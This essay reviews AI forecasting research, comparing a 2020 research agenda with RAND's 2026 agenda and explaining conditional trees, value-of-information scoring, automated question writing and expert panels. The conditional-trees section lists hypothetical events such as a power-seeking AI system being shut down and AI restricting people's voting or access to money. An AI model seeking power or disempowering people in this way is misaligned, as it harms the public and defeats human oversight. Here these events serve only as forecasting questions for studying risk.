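The most obvious miss was the low rating of a question about the impact of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, on AI capabilities in general. It scored 3.34 for importance, well below average, shortly before large language models came to dominate the field. The team looked up the panelists' citation counts in February 2020, so the ratings probably predate GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced that May, but GPT-2 was already a year old. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted the low score and attributed it to raters' preference for general questions. In the same cluster, the two general questions, about scenarios and paths, scored above 4, while the two specific ones, about language and new applications, scored below 3.5.

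The question's below-average score is weak evidence that the experts failed to see language models coming. Nine people rated it, with a standard deviation of 1.30, so the standard error is about 0.43 and the score is only slightly more than one standard error below the average. The question was also vague, so someone could have expected great things from language models and still doubted that "what impact does NLP have" was useful to study.

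The score for improving the conventions for forecasting questions and answers is better evidence of a mistake. Ten people gave it an average of 3.30, and they mostly agreed with each other (standard deviation 0.67). The panel knew the field well but considered question wording a secondary problem, even though AI Impacts had already found that two ways of asking experts about human-level AI produced answers more than 60 years apart.

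Some other low-scoring questions have since become central. The panel gave 3.40 to the question of why progress is faster on some metrics than others, and 3.42 to whether forecasters should focus on capabilities or impacts. Sarma and colleagues devote much of their discussion of definitions to the gaps between capability, deployment and social change. They also treat the unevenness of AI abilities as a serious problem for forecasting AGI, because a system that beats humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain.

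The top-ranked questions have stayed relevant, mostly because they are so general. Forecasters in any field and any decade could reasonably say that validation matters most. Ranking the specific questions depended more on judging where AI was going, and the panel did less well on those. So Gruetzemacher and colleagues were right to tell readers not to drop a question because of a low score.

### Whether the agenda led to later work

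Researchers have since pursued several of the agenda's suggestions. Gruetzemacher's team had wanted an evaluation of the AI questions on Metaculus and how they resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023) published such an analysis of 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examined the largest misses in one competition. The agenda also included a proposal for a public repository of data on AI progress, and Epoch AI now maintains databases of training compute, hardware and costs. Economists as well as AI researchers, including Karger and colleagues, have taken up the question of automation.

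Progress on literature reviews was slower than expected. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues called them low-hanging fruit, gave them the highest priority and recommended them to newcomers. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, but in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still thought a more systematic treatment of the forecasting literature would be valuable and said they had not provided one.

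None of this shows that the agenda caused the later work. The panelists already worked on AI forecasting or close to it, so a list of what they considered important would partly predict what they and their colleagues did next, even if nobody read it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong in August 2020 and mentioned that most of the fifteen panelists belonged to that community. Many people later published AI forecasts on the forum.

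Citations are a poor guide to the agenda's influence. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers, cites the agenda for the general point that governing AI requires understanding where it is heading. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), which fits growth curves to AI development, lists the agenda among its references. Sarma and colleagues cover much of the same ground as the agenda but do not cite it.

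Stronger evidence would be a researcher or funder saying that they chose a project because it was on the list. The nearest thing in the LessWrong discussion is a reply to a reader who thought that getting traction on the questions might be the harder step. The person replying agreed and said that the team was working on a few parts of the agenda in another project, which is evidence that the agenda's authors followed it at least a little.

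### How RAND drew up its agenda

Four authors produced RAND's 2026 agenda without a panel or ratings. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher wrote outlines and large language models turned them into drafts. The team used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro at first, and later Claude Opus 4.5. They then checked the drafts, added recent publications and sent sections back to the models for revision, often dozens of times. Sarma and colleagues say that human judgment guided every substantive decision but that the models wrote most of the prose.

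The drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so each author checked every reference in a final pass. This is a reasonable way to catch false statements but is less useful for finding omissions. The models drew on their training, which presumably favours widely discussed work, and the team deliberately organised the report around the best-known frameworks. The 2020 agenda may be missing for these reasons, although people writing without AI often overlook relevant papers too.

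The team did get comments from people who disagree about AI, including Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have both published influential timeline forecasts, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread through the economy slowly. But readers cannot tell whether these reviewers agreed with the proposals or how they would have ranked them.

### What recurs and what is new

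Sarma and colleagues present their agenda as a request for proposals, the document a funder publishes to invite grant applications. Each of its five areas has a gap, an objective and a list of projects, but no budgets or deadlines. The table compares these areas with the closest items from 2020 and shows importance scores in brackets.

| Area in 2026 | Closest items in 2020 | Main additions in 2026 | Who should act |
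|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial validation of models | Validating forecasts (4.62) | Replication and attempts to break leading models | Academics, government and civil society |
| Intermediate milestones | Near-term targets (4.48); question conventions (3.30) | Using short-term records to weight long-term forecasts | Forecasting platforms and their funders |
| Capability measurement | Metrics (4.26); benchmark signal (4.20) | Permanent testing bodies with access to unreleased models | Government, philanthropy and independent evaluators |
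| Economic diffusion | Automation of tasks (4.12) | Models of regulatory and organisational obstacles | Economists, with usage data from AI companies |
| Monitoring | Indicators of progress (4.10) | Tracking how much AI research AI systems do | AI companies, sharing data with regulators |

In 2020, validation mainly meant comparing forecasts with outcomes. Sarma and colleagues also want independent teams to test the models behind the forecasts, since a model of AGI timelines may be influential for years before anyone can compare its answer with reality. They propose that these teams rebuild the models, vary the assumptions and look for conditions under which the predictions fail. Their main example is Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which uses biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system. It then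 projects when developers will be able to afford that much computing power.

A simplified version shows why this is worth doing. Suppose the computing power available for training grows by a factor of g each year, and the model's estimate of the requirement is too low by a factor of F. The predicted date will be too early by:

error in years = log F ÷ log g

If computing power grows fourfold each year, roughly the recent rate for leading AI models, a thousandfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the forecast date by about five years. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the same error moves it by about twenty years. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by factors this large, so a reviewer who changed only the requirement could seriously misjudge how sensitive the forecast is to that error.

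The work on intermediate milestones is meant to avoid the long wait for questions to resolve, which made long-term forecasting score so badly in 2020. Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on questions that resolve in six to 24 months, and want researchers to use the results to decide whose long-term forecasts deserve more weight. This works only if people who forecast well on short-term questions also do so on longer ones, and they admit that whether this holds is an open problem. They also ask for standard question formats, which the 2020 panel considered fairly unimportant.

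The emphasis in capability measurement has moved from choosing good benchmarks to replacing them quickly enough. In 2020, when researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. There were also signs that the questions had leaked into training data. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed a hidden answer option 57% of the time. They therefore want standing organisations that keep writing new tests and keep some of them secret.

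Events have since supported them, while undermining one of their examples. They praise FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, for being designed to last far longer than ordinary benchmarks. According to Todd, models had reached 94% on it by September 2026.

The section on economic diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy, goes beyond the 2020 question of which tasks machines could automate. It also covers how regulation, management and missing infrastructure delay the use of AI. Even AI's effect on a single worker is hard to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues want continuous measurement because most such studies tested tools well behind the best available.

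Monitoring has changed the most. None of the questions the 2020 panel rated was about AI systems speeding up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues regard as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress. They suggest tracking the share of code and experiments AI agents produce, along with error rates and the kinds of problems researchers hand over to them. But AI could do a growing share of the work without progress speeding up, for instance if new ideas are getting harder to find. The nearest item in 2020 was a method, "immersive observation of AI labs", which scored 3.84 for importance but only 3.03 for feasibility. The low feasibility score still seems right, because companies have the data and, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, each has competitive reasons not to be the first to share it.

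The 2026 agenda includes hybrid methods, which the panel ranked highest in 2020, but does not call them that. For very short timelines, Sarma and colleagues imagine something like quantitative finance, with many statistical models processing frequent data and human analysts adjusting the results. The agenda mostly drops the 2020 question about harmful forecasts. It covers how to protect company secrets and sensitive security details, but contains no project on when a forecast itself would be dangerous to publish.

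The intended readers are also very different. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote for junior researchers and people from neighbouring fields, and many of their projects needed little more than a spreadsheet and some willing students. They advised beginners not to survey AI experts, because too many surveys could exhaust the small group of people willing to answer. Sarma and colleagues address US agencies, philanthropic funders and AI companies, because much of their agenda requires money or access that individual researchers don't have. They also name RAND among the evaluation groups that need more support, so RAND would benefit if funders accepted the proposal, though that is no reason to reject it.

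### Disagreement and very short timelines

The 2020 team averaged its panelists' views into scores. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They divide the factual and theoretical disputes about AGI into three questions: whether current methods can reach it, how fast it would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve once it matched humans.

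An average forecast can hide disagreement about both when AGI will arrive and what it will do. In an invented example, two experts each give an 18% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035 and then transform the economy within five years. One thinks AGI is 90% likely to arrive by 2035 but has only a 20% chance of transforming the economy that fast. The other thinks AGI is 20% likely to arrive by then but would have a 90% chance of transforming the economy that fast. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the first expert's forecast would rise to 20% and the second's to 90%.

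This is a strong argument for recording the parts of a forecast separately, but a weaker one against combining opinions. Averages are often more accurate than individual forecasts, and a government deciding how much to spend eventually has to settle on a view of the odds. Setting out a disagreement also won't necessarily resolve it. Sarma and colleagues themselves think that current data on adoption and productivity fit both fast and slow diffusion, and that the dispute may last until much more capable systems exist.

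They also acknowledge that most of the agenda's research will come too late to matter if AGI arrives within a few years. They present the agenda anyway because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and because they think neglecting forecasting infrastructure that turned out to be needed would be far worse than building it unnecessarily.

That argument is a reasonable defence of doing some of the work, but it does not show how much to do. In an earlier chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn that arguments from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending because such arguments leave out other uses of the money. The possibility of short timelines should at least affect the order of projects. A team could compare the assumptions of existing models or agree on standard question formats within months, whereas new institutions and validated models of economic diffusion would probably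 take years. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with actions that people can carry out quickly, but they do not sort the agenda's projects this way.

### Why decision-makers make little use of forecasts

Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference their choices would make. They cite no study for this, but the explanation is plausible. A minister who hears there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident still doesn't know whether a proposed safety rule would help.

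Suppose a forecaster thinks the government is equally likely to adopt the rule or not. An overall risk of 20% could mean 20% either way, in which case the rule is useless. It could also mean 30% without the rule and 10% with it. The minister needs the difference:

net benefit = loss × (risk without the rule − risk with the rule) − cost

If an accident would cost 100 units and the rule costs 5, adopting the rule loses 5 units in the first case and gains 15 in the second. This is the argument for conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another happens. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

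Conditional forecasts can still mislead. If governments mostly adopt strict rules after alarming incidents, accidents may be more common in the futures with strict rules, even if the rules work. A careless reader would conclude from an accurate forecast that the rules cause accidents. Question writers can reduce this risk by stating what everyone knows at the moment of the decision and asking about both choices from that point. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because only one choice will happen and the forecast for the other can never resolve.

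Decision-makers may also understand a forecast and have good reasons not to change their plans. Two officials can accept the same probabilities but differ in their budgets, legal powers or tolerance for risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest treating forecasts partly as military planners treat scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is sensible up to a point, but no government can prepare fully for every scenario, and choosing among them still requires considering how likely each one is.

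### Forecasts that change what they predict

Another objection is that forecasts of AI can change what happens. Predictions of rapid progress may speed it up by attracting money and talent, while predictions of disaster may lead to precautions that prevent it. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and think it could help people coordinate or make a shared mistake worse.

Reflexivity also causes trouble for scoring. Suppose an AI milestone has a 20% chance of happening by some date if forecasters publicly give it no chance, and the true chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the published forecast:

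true chance = 0.2 + 0.5 × published forecast

The only accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it makes the true chance 40%. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, but publishing 0% would leave the true chance at 20% and give a better expected score of 0.20. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Few forecasts are this influential. One person's prediction of next year's benchmark scores probably changes nothing, so reflexivity is a poor reason to dismiss short-term tournaments. It matters more for prominent timeline forecasts, especially those from company leaders who also decide how much to invest. Conditional questions can help here too, such as how high the risk would be if governments took no new measures.

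Moore's Law is a well-documented case of a forecast that changed decisions. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a regular rate. The US semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which companies and governments relied on to plan research and investment. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's view that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that didn't keep up with the trend would fall behind its competitors.

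This also weakens a favourite argument for long-term forecasting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that Moore's Law might count as a successful long-term forecast because it held for nearly 50 years. But if the industry was working to keep up with the prediction, its long run is partly evidence of successful coordination, and weaker evidence of how well extrapolation would work when nobody is trying to make the prediction come true.

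For AI, some of the evidence comes from exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. This suggests that beliefs about AI affect the advice people give. But the beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so people who were already inclined to act aggressively may have found that belief more convincing. Advice given in an exercise may also differ from what a government would actually decide.

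Policy discussions may rely on forecasts less than forecasters would like. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting on AGI risk that two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined. The participants discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking however AI develops. If an action truly fits that description, a better forecast will not change the decision to take it, though it could still affect when the government does more.

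Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for forecasting, and recommend that governments agree in advance on what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. They don't want such thresholds to trigger new policies automatically, because it is hard to know beforehand what a milestone will mean. They also point out that AI systems have already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, without any one of them changing policy dramatically.

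## Choosing questions by how much the answers would change a forecast

To agree in advance on which AI milestones should make them reconsider their plans, governments need a way to tell which milestones are informative. The 2020 panel's ratings are of little help because each panelist used their own definition of "important". Forecasting researchers have since developed a more exact standard for question sets, by which a question is valuable if its answer would change people's forecast of something they care about more than the question itself.

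### Breaking a large question into small ones

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting tournaments. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but nobody could write a rule that settles this by a fixed date. Forecasters can instead predict whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash near disputed islands within a year, which anyone can check, but one clash would reveal little about China's intentions. Tetlock accepted that critics could compare tournaments to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

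Tetlock's solution was to write a cluster of small questions, each of which bears a little on the large one. For China, these might cover naval clashes, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. Muehlhauser, in *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*, connected the method, called Bayesian question clustering, with AI. The name refers to Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

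The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an answer is if the large claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that China is becoming more aggressive, or odds of 1 to 3. If a naval clash is twice as likely if China is becoming more aggressive than if it isn't, seeing one raises the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. Two more pieces of equally strong evidence would raise them to 8 to 3, or 73%, but only if the evidence is independent. If a single crisis leads to a clash, a fishing dispute and a larger defence budget, an analyst who counts all three in full will become far too confident.

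The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version on a forecasting platform called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started with three scenarios for 2025 that differed in how tense US–China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities to represent each trend. They then asked roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, to predict these quantities, and compared the predictions with a projection from past data.

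For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Page and colleagues divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. They averaged this with the figures for visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, which gave 0.6 for rising tensions.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But by far the largest departure, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which supported the third scenario, with low tensions and a global remote workforce. If they had simply added up the departures for and against each scenario, the third would have come first. They chose not to because choosing weights would have introduced more error. That was sensible, but it left readers with no stated reason to discount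 the figure for remote jobs. Foretell showed how surprising each number would be, but not how much a surprise should change the estimated likelihood of each scenario.

A later trial came closer to this. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, and collected forecasts from them and from nearly 400 members of the public. The experts and policymakers who expected the relationship to improve (the optimists) gave significantly different forecasts from the rest (the pessimists) on three quantities, including the value of large technology companies' defence contracts. The public agreed with the pessimists on all three. The two groups also disagreed about the effect of a stronger US technology sector, which nearly half of the optimists and none of the pessimists thought would improve the relationship.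 A forecast of the sector's strength could not settle that disagreement.

### How conditional trees work

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people how much the answer to each question would change their forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to what it called the ultimate question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

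Between May 2022 and October 2023, the team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom worked in AI safety, AI governance or machine learning. The team found the experts through recommendations, and 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10%. The group was worried, but the team wanted to collect good questions, not measure expert opinion.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and raise the risk of extinction a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. This produced a conditional tree, in which every event has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch,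 each leading to a different probability of extinction. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose suggestion led to one of the most valuable questions, but people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria, and adjusted some thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. One expert worried that AI systems might take away people's power. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or pass one of several similar thresholds for frozen assets, restricted movement, lost internet access, or exclusion from housing and jobs.

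Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well also ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The team kept eleven questions, most of them high scorers, and later brought back two it had eliminated. The superforecasters were then told to spend about 20 minutes on each of these 13 questions and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. Eleven worried experts answered a shorter survey.

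### Measuring the value of an answer

The measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how far learning the answer to one question is expected to move a forecast on another. Call the ultimate event U and the smaller event C. The forecaster gives P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of U if C happens. The remaining probability follows from these:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

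To measure the size of a change in belief, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a change from an old probability b to a new probability a, it is:

KL = a × log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

VOI is the average of the changes that the two answers would cause, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL from P(U) to P(U|C) + P(not C) × KL from P(U) to P(U|not C)

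People who are already nearly certain about U have little left to learn, so their VOI is always low. To allow for this, the team divides VOI by its largest possible value, which is the value of learning U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

Suppose U has a 10% chance and C a 20% chance, and U would have a 30% chance if C happened and a 5% chance if it didn't. The forecasts are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Moving from 10% to 30% is a change of 0.222 bits, and moving from 10% to 5% is a change of 0.024 bits. The VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits, which is 13.6% of the 0.469-bit maximum.

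A more dramatic event might have a 0.1% chance of happening, but would raise the probability of U from 10% to 90% if it did. A "yes" would change the forecast by 2.54 bits, more than eleven times as much as a "yes" in the first example. But 999 times in 1,000 the answer is "no", which only lowers the forecast from 10% to about 9.9%. The VOI is therefore 0.0025 bits, or 0.54% of the maximum, and the first question is about 25 times as informative.

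This does not make it 25 times as useful to someone making a decision. If a government would act only when the risk exceeded 40%, the first question could never affect its decision, because the answers would put the risk at 30% or 5%. The dramatic event would have a small chance of changing the decision. VOI in bits measures how much people expect to learn, which is a good way to choose questions when nobody knows yet which decisions will depend on them. A government that does know should choose questions whose answers could move its risk estimate past the threshold for acting.

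### What the superforecasters and experts found informative

The team compared its questions with the platform questions with the most users. On average, its questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). Nine of its 13 questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. The table shows some of the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

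| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI restricts many people's access to money, voting, travel or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
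| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

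Even the best question would leave the superforecasters with about 94% of their uncertainty, and they might have to wait until 2050 for the answer. The best question for 2030 would leave more than 96%. The five highest scores add up to 14.5%, and the real total is probably lower because the questions overlap. For example, if AI has killed a million people, developers have probably also had to shut down a dangerous system.

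The team tested four of the top questions together by asking the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers. The seven who replied put the risk of extinction at 0.94% on average. Their average estimate would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. This range is large enough to affect policy, but at either end people could still reasonably disagree about whether AI will cause extinction.

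The low scores are partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and U is impossible without it. Learning whether the event happens is worth 57% of the maximum for someone who gives U a 10% chance, but only 20% for someone who gives U a 0.1% chance, since U would remain very unlikely even if the event happened. Dividing by the maximum therefore does not make sceptics and worriers fully comparable. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average in the main survey and the experts put it at 17%, which may help explain why the highest expert score was more than twice the highest superforecaster score.

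The experts also considered questions about 2050 and 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% for the later years and 0.63% for 2030 (p = .043). This poses a problem for Tetlock's original idea of learning about the distant future from questions that resolve soon. The superforecasters' average scores were about the same for both periods.

The two groups often disagreed about which questions mattered. The experts' top question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its developers intended. On average, the superforecasters thought a "yes" would make extinction slightly less likely, perhaps because they took it to mean that no AI that powerful existed. A question's informativeness therefore depends on whose forecast it is meant to inform. For disputes, the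 team used a related measure called the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

### How far to trust the ranking

The averages depend heavily on a few people. In the 2030 question about access to money and voting, one superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The formulas turn these numbers into a score of 25% of the maximum, while the other seven raters must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Without that one rating, the 2030 questions would be roughly six times as informative as the platform questions, rather than nine times. The top question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues reply that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one, but eight people are too few to tell.

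The comparison also favoured the team's questions. The team had picked most of them because they scored well in the quick round, either with the same superforecasters or with the people who ranked questions on the experts' behalf, while the platform questions had only attracted a lot of users. Platforms don't try to choose informative questions, so theirs were fairly easy to beat. As a check, the team included two questions drawn at random from those that did badly in the quick round, and these scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the leading platform questions. The nine-fold advantage therefore applies to a selected group of questions, and a typical question among the 75 may have had little or no advantage.

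The quick round was also an unreliable filter. It eliminated the question that later came first with the superforecasters. One of the two randomly drawn questions, about AI making purchases, came second among the experts' seven questions for 2030.

The statistical evidence is modest. For 2050 to 2070, the team's questions scored eleven times as high as the platform questions, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). A strict correction for two comparisons would leave the 2030 result exactly at the usual significance threshold. No two of the team's questions differed significantly, so their order in the list is even less informative than the order of the 2020 agenda.

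A deeper problem is that VOI relies on people's predictions of their own reactions. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This was a larger change than they and their colleagues expected, on average, from a "yes" to most of the questions. Recent events may have persuaded them, or thinking through the scenarios may have. At probabilities this small, it is also hard to tell whether a move from 0.1% to 0.4% reflects a change in belief or just a different guess.

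People may also overlook some consequences of an event. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that an alarming incident could reduce the risk of extinction by making governments and companies take AI more seriously. The experts, however, thought one such incident would nearly double the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its studies, a similar group had expected incidents with many deaths to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. Apparently, the details of a question can affect even whether experts raise or lower their forecasts.

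The study is still some evidence that asking experts what would change their minds yields better questions than choosing them by popularity. Nine of 13 is a clear majority, and the team found that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of 31 expert suggestions about alignment. But a different group of eight raters could easily have changed the sizes of the advantages and the order of the questions.

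### Automated question writing

The method also takes a lot of work. It took 24 interviews, 75 sets of resolution criteria and hours of forecasting. Experts were also much less willing to judge questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with only one or two questions from each, and think language models could do some of the writing and filtering.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions with almost no human labour. The team started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access suggested up to seven rough questions about each, and other agents added resolution criteria, producing 14,073 questions. Further agents rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it, and kept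 only those with the top rating on all three. After removing duplicates, the team had 1,499 questions left, about one in nine.

The surviving questions were mostly sound. A human forecaster checked 100 of them and found three that should have been cancelled because nobody could resolve them properly. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were sound. They also estimate that Metaculus has to cancel about 8% of its own questions, but the system's cancellation rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it may be no better than Metaculus. The system resolved about 95% of the questions correctly. Other expert forecasters judged 149 of the questions. They accepted about three quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

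Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, was less impressed by AI-written questions. Adler, who leads question writing at the forecasting company Good Judgment, tried four leading chatbots on the war in Ukraine. Gemini wrote questions that needed exact casualty counts, which nobody has, and Claude asked about a 50% change in sanctions without saying how to measure it. Adler admits to a professional interest in whether chatbots can do this work. His result is compatible with that of Bosse's team, because he looked at what chatbots wrote from a single prompt, while the team threw away most of what its agents wrote.

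Automatically generated questions can also have a bias that is hard to see in any single question. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), when a model writes questions from articles about events that have already happened, the set contains too many surprisingly specific events that came true. A forecaster who knows this can do well by saying "yes" to events that should have seemed unlikely. Bosse and colleagues avoided this bias by asking about the following months, but their questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months nearly always had the answer "no".

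None of these checks measured whether the answers would change anyone's mind about a larger question. Bosse's team wanted questions for testing AI forecasters and treated relevance to decisions as a secondary aim. Hillebrandt (2026) moved somewhat closer to that aim with a system, built on the same platform, that turns research papers into forecasting questions and filters them by importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency. But a question about an important subject can still have an answer that everyone expects.

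Bosse and colleagues did find some support for breaking questions down. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller ones, and a model researched and forecast those before another model answered the original. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the smaller questions helped in 94.4% of random resamples of the data, just short of the usual standard of evidence. Using the smaller questions also involved extra research, done two days later, so the improvement may not be due to the breakdown itself.

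### Checking questions against real changes in belief

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an early test, at a 2023 forecasting conference, of whether language models can write informative questions. Half the people in a session wrote smaller questions about hard topics, such as the future share of same-sex marriages, and the other half judged the questions by value of information (VOI). The judges rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people, without knowing which were which. But the test was very small, and it again relied on people's predictions of how they would update.

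In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) replaced those predictions with actual movements in market prices. They took 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and asked eight language models to write, for each one, a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. The models saw only news from before the period began. Another AI agent found out when each smaller question resolved, and the team compared the original question's average price in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after. Smaller questions that could not be resolved scored zero.

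A market shows only how prices react to the answer that came true. But over many questions, likely and unlikely answers occur about as often as their probabilities imply, so the average KL change is an unbiased estimate of the average VOI. This average is useful for comparing models but not for judging a single question.

More capable models wrote more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between VOI and general ability. But the best three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times instead of the times when the smaller questions resolved, and the weaker models did no better than the baseline. Bosse's system usually wrote valid questions, but it is evidently much harder to write one whose answer moves a market.

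The test may somewhat underrate good questions. If traders anticipate an answer, the price moves before the question resolves, and the 24-hour comparison misses most of the change. Unrelated news on the same day has the opposite effect, because the comparison then includes price movement that the answer didn't cause. Dai and colleagues found that smaller questions from the higher-scoring models helped other forecasters, on average, to predict the original outcome, so the scores seem to measure something useful.

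Market prices are less useful for forecasting human extinction by 2100, because few traders will wait that long to be paid. The best available test of the conditional trees is to ask the same people again. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this from 2030, as their first questions resolve, to see whether participants change their forecasts by as much as they said they would. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction by 2100, four of the most informative smaller questions, and how likely extinction would be given each answer to each of the four.

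## Asking one panel of experts the same questions over time

After its study of conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which lets it see, long before 2030, how people's forecasts change. Since June 2025, the panel has answered a new set of forecasting questions about once a month. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public in the first three waves.

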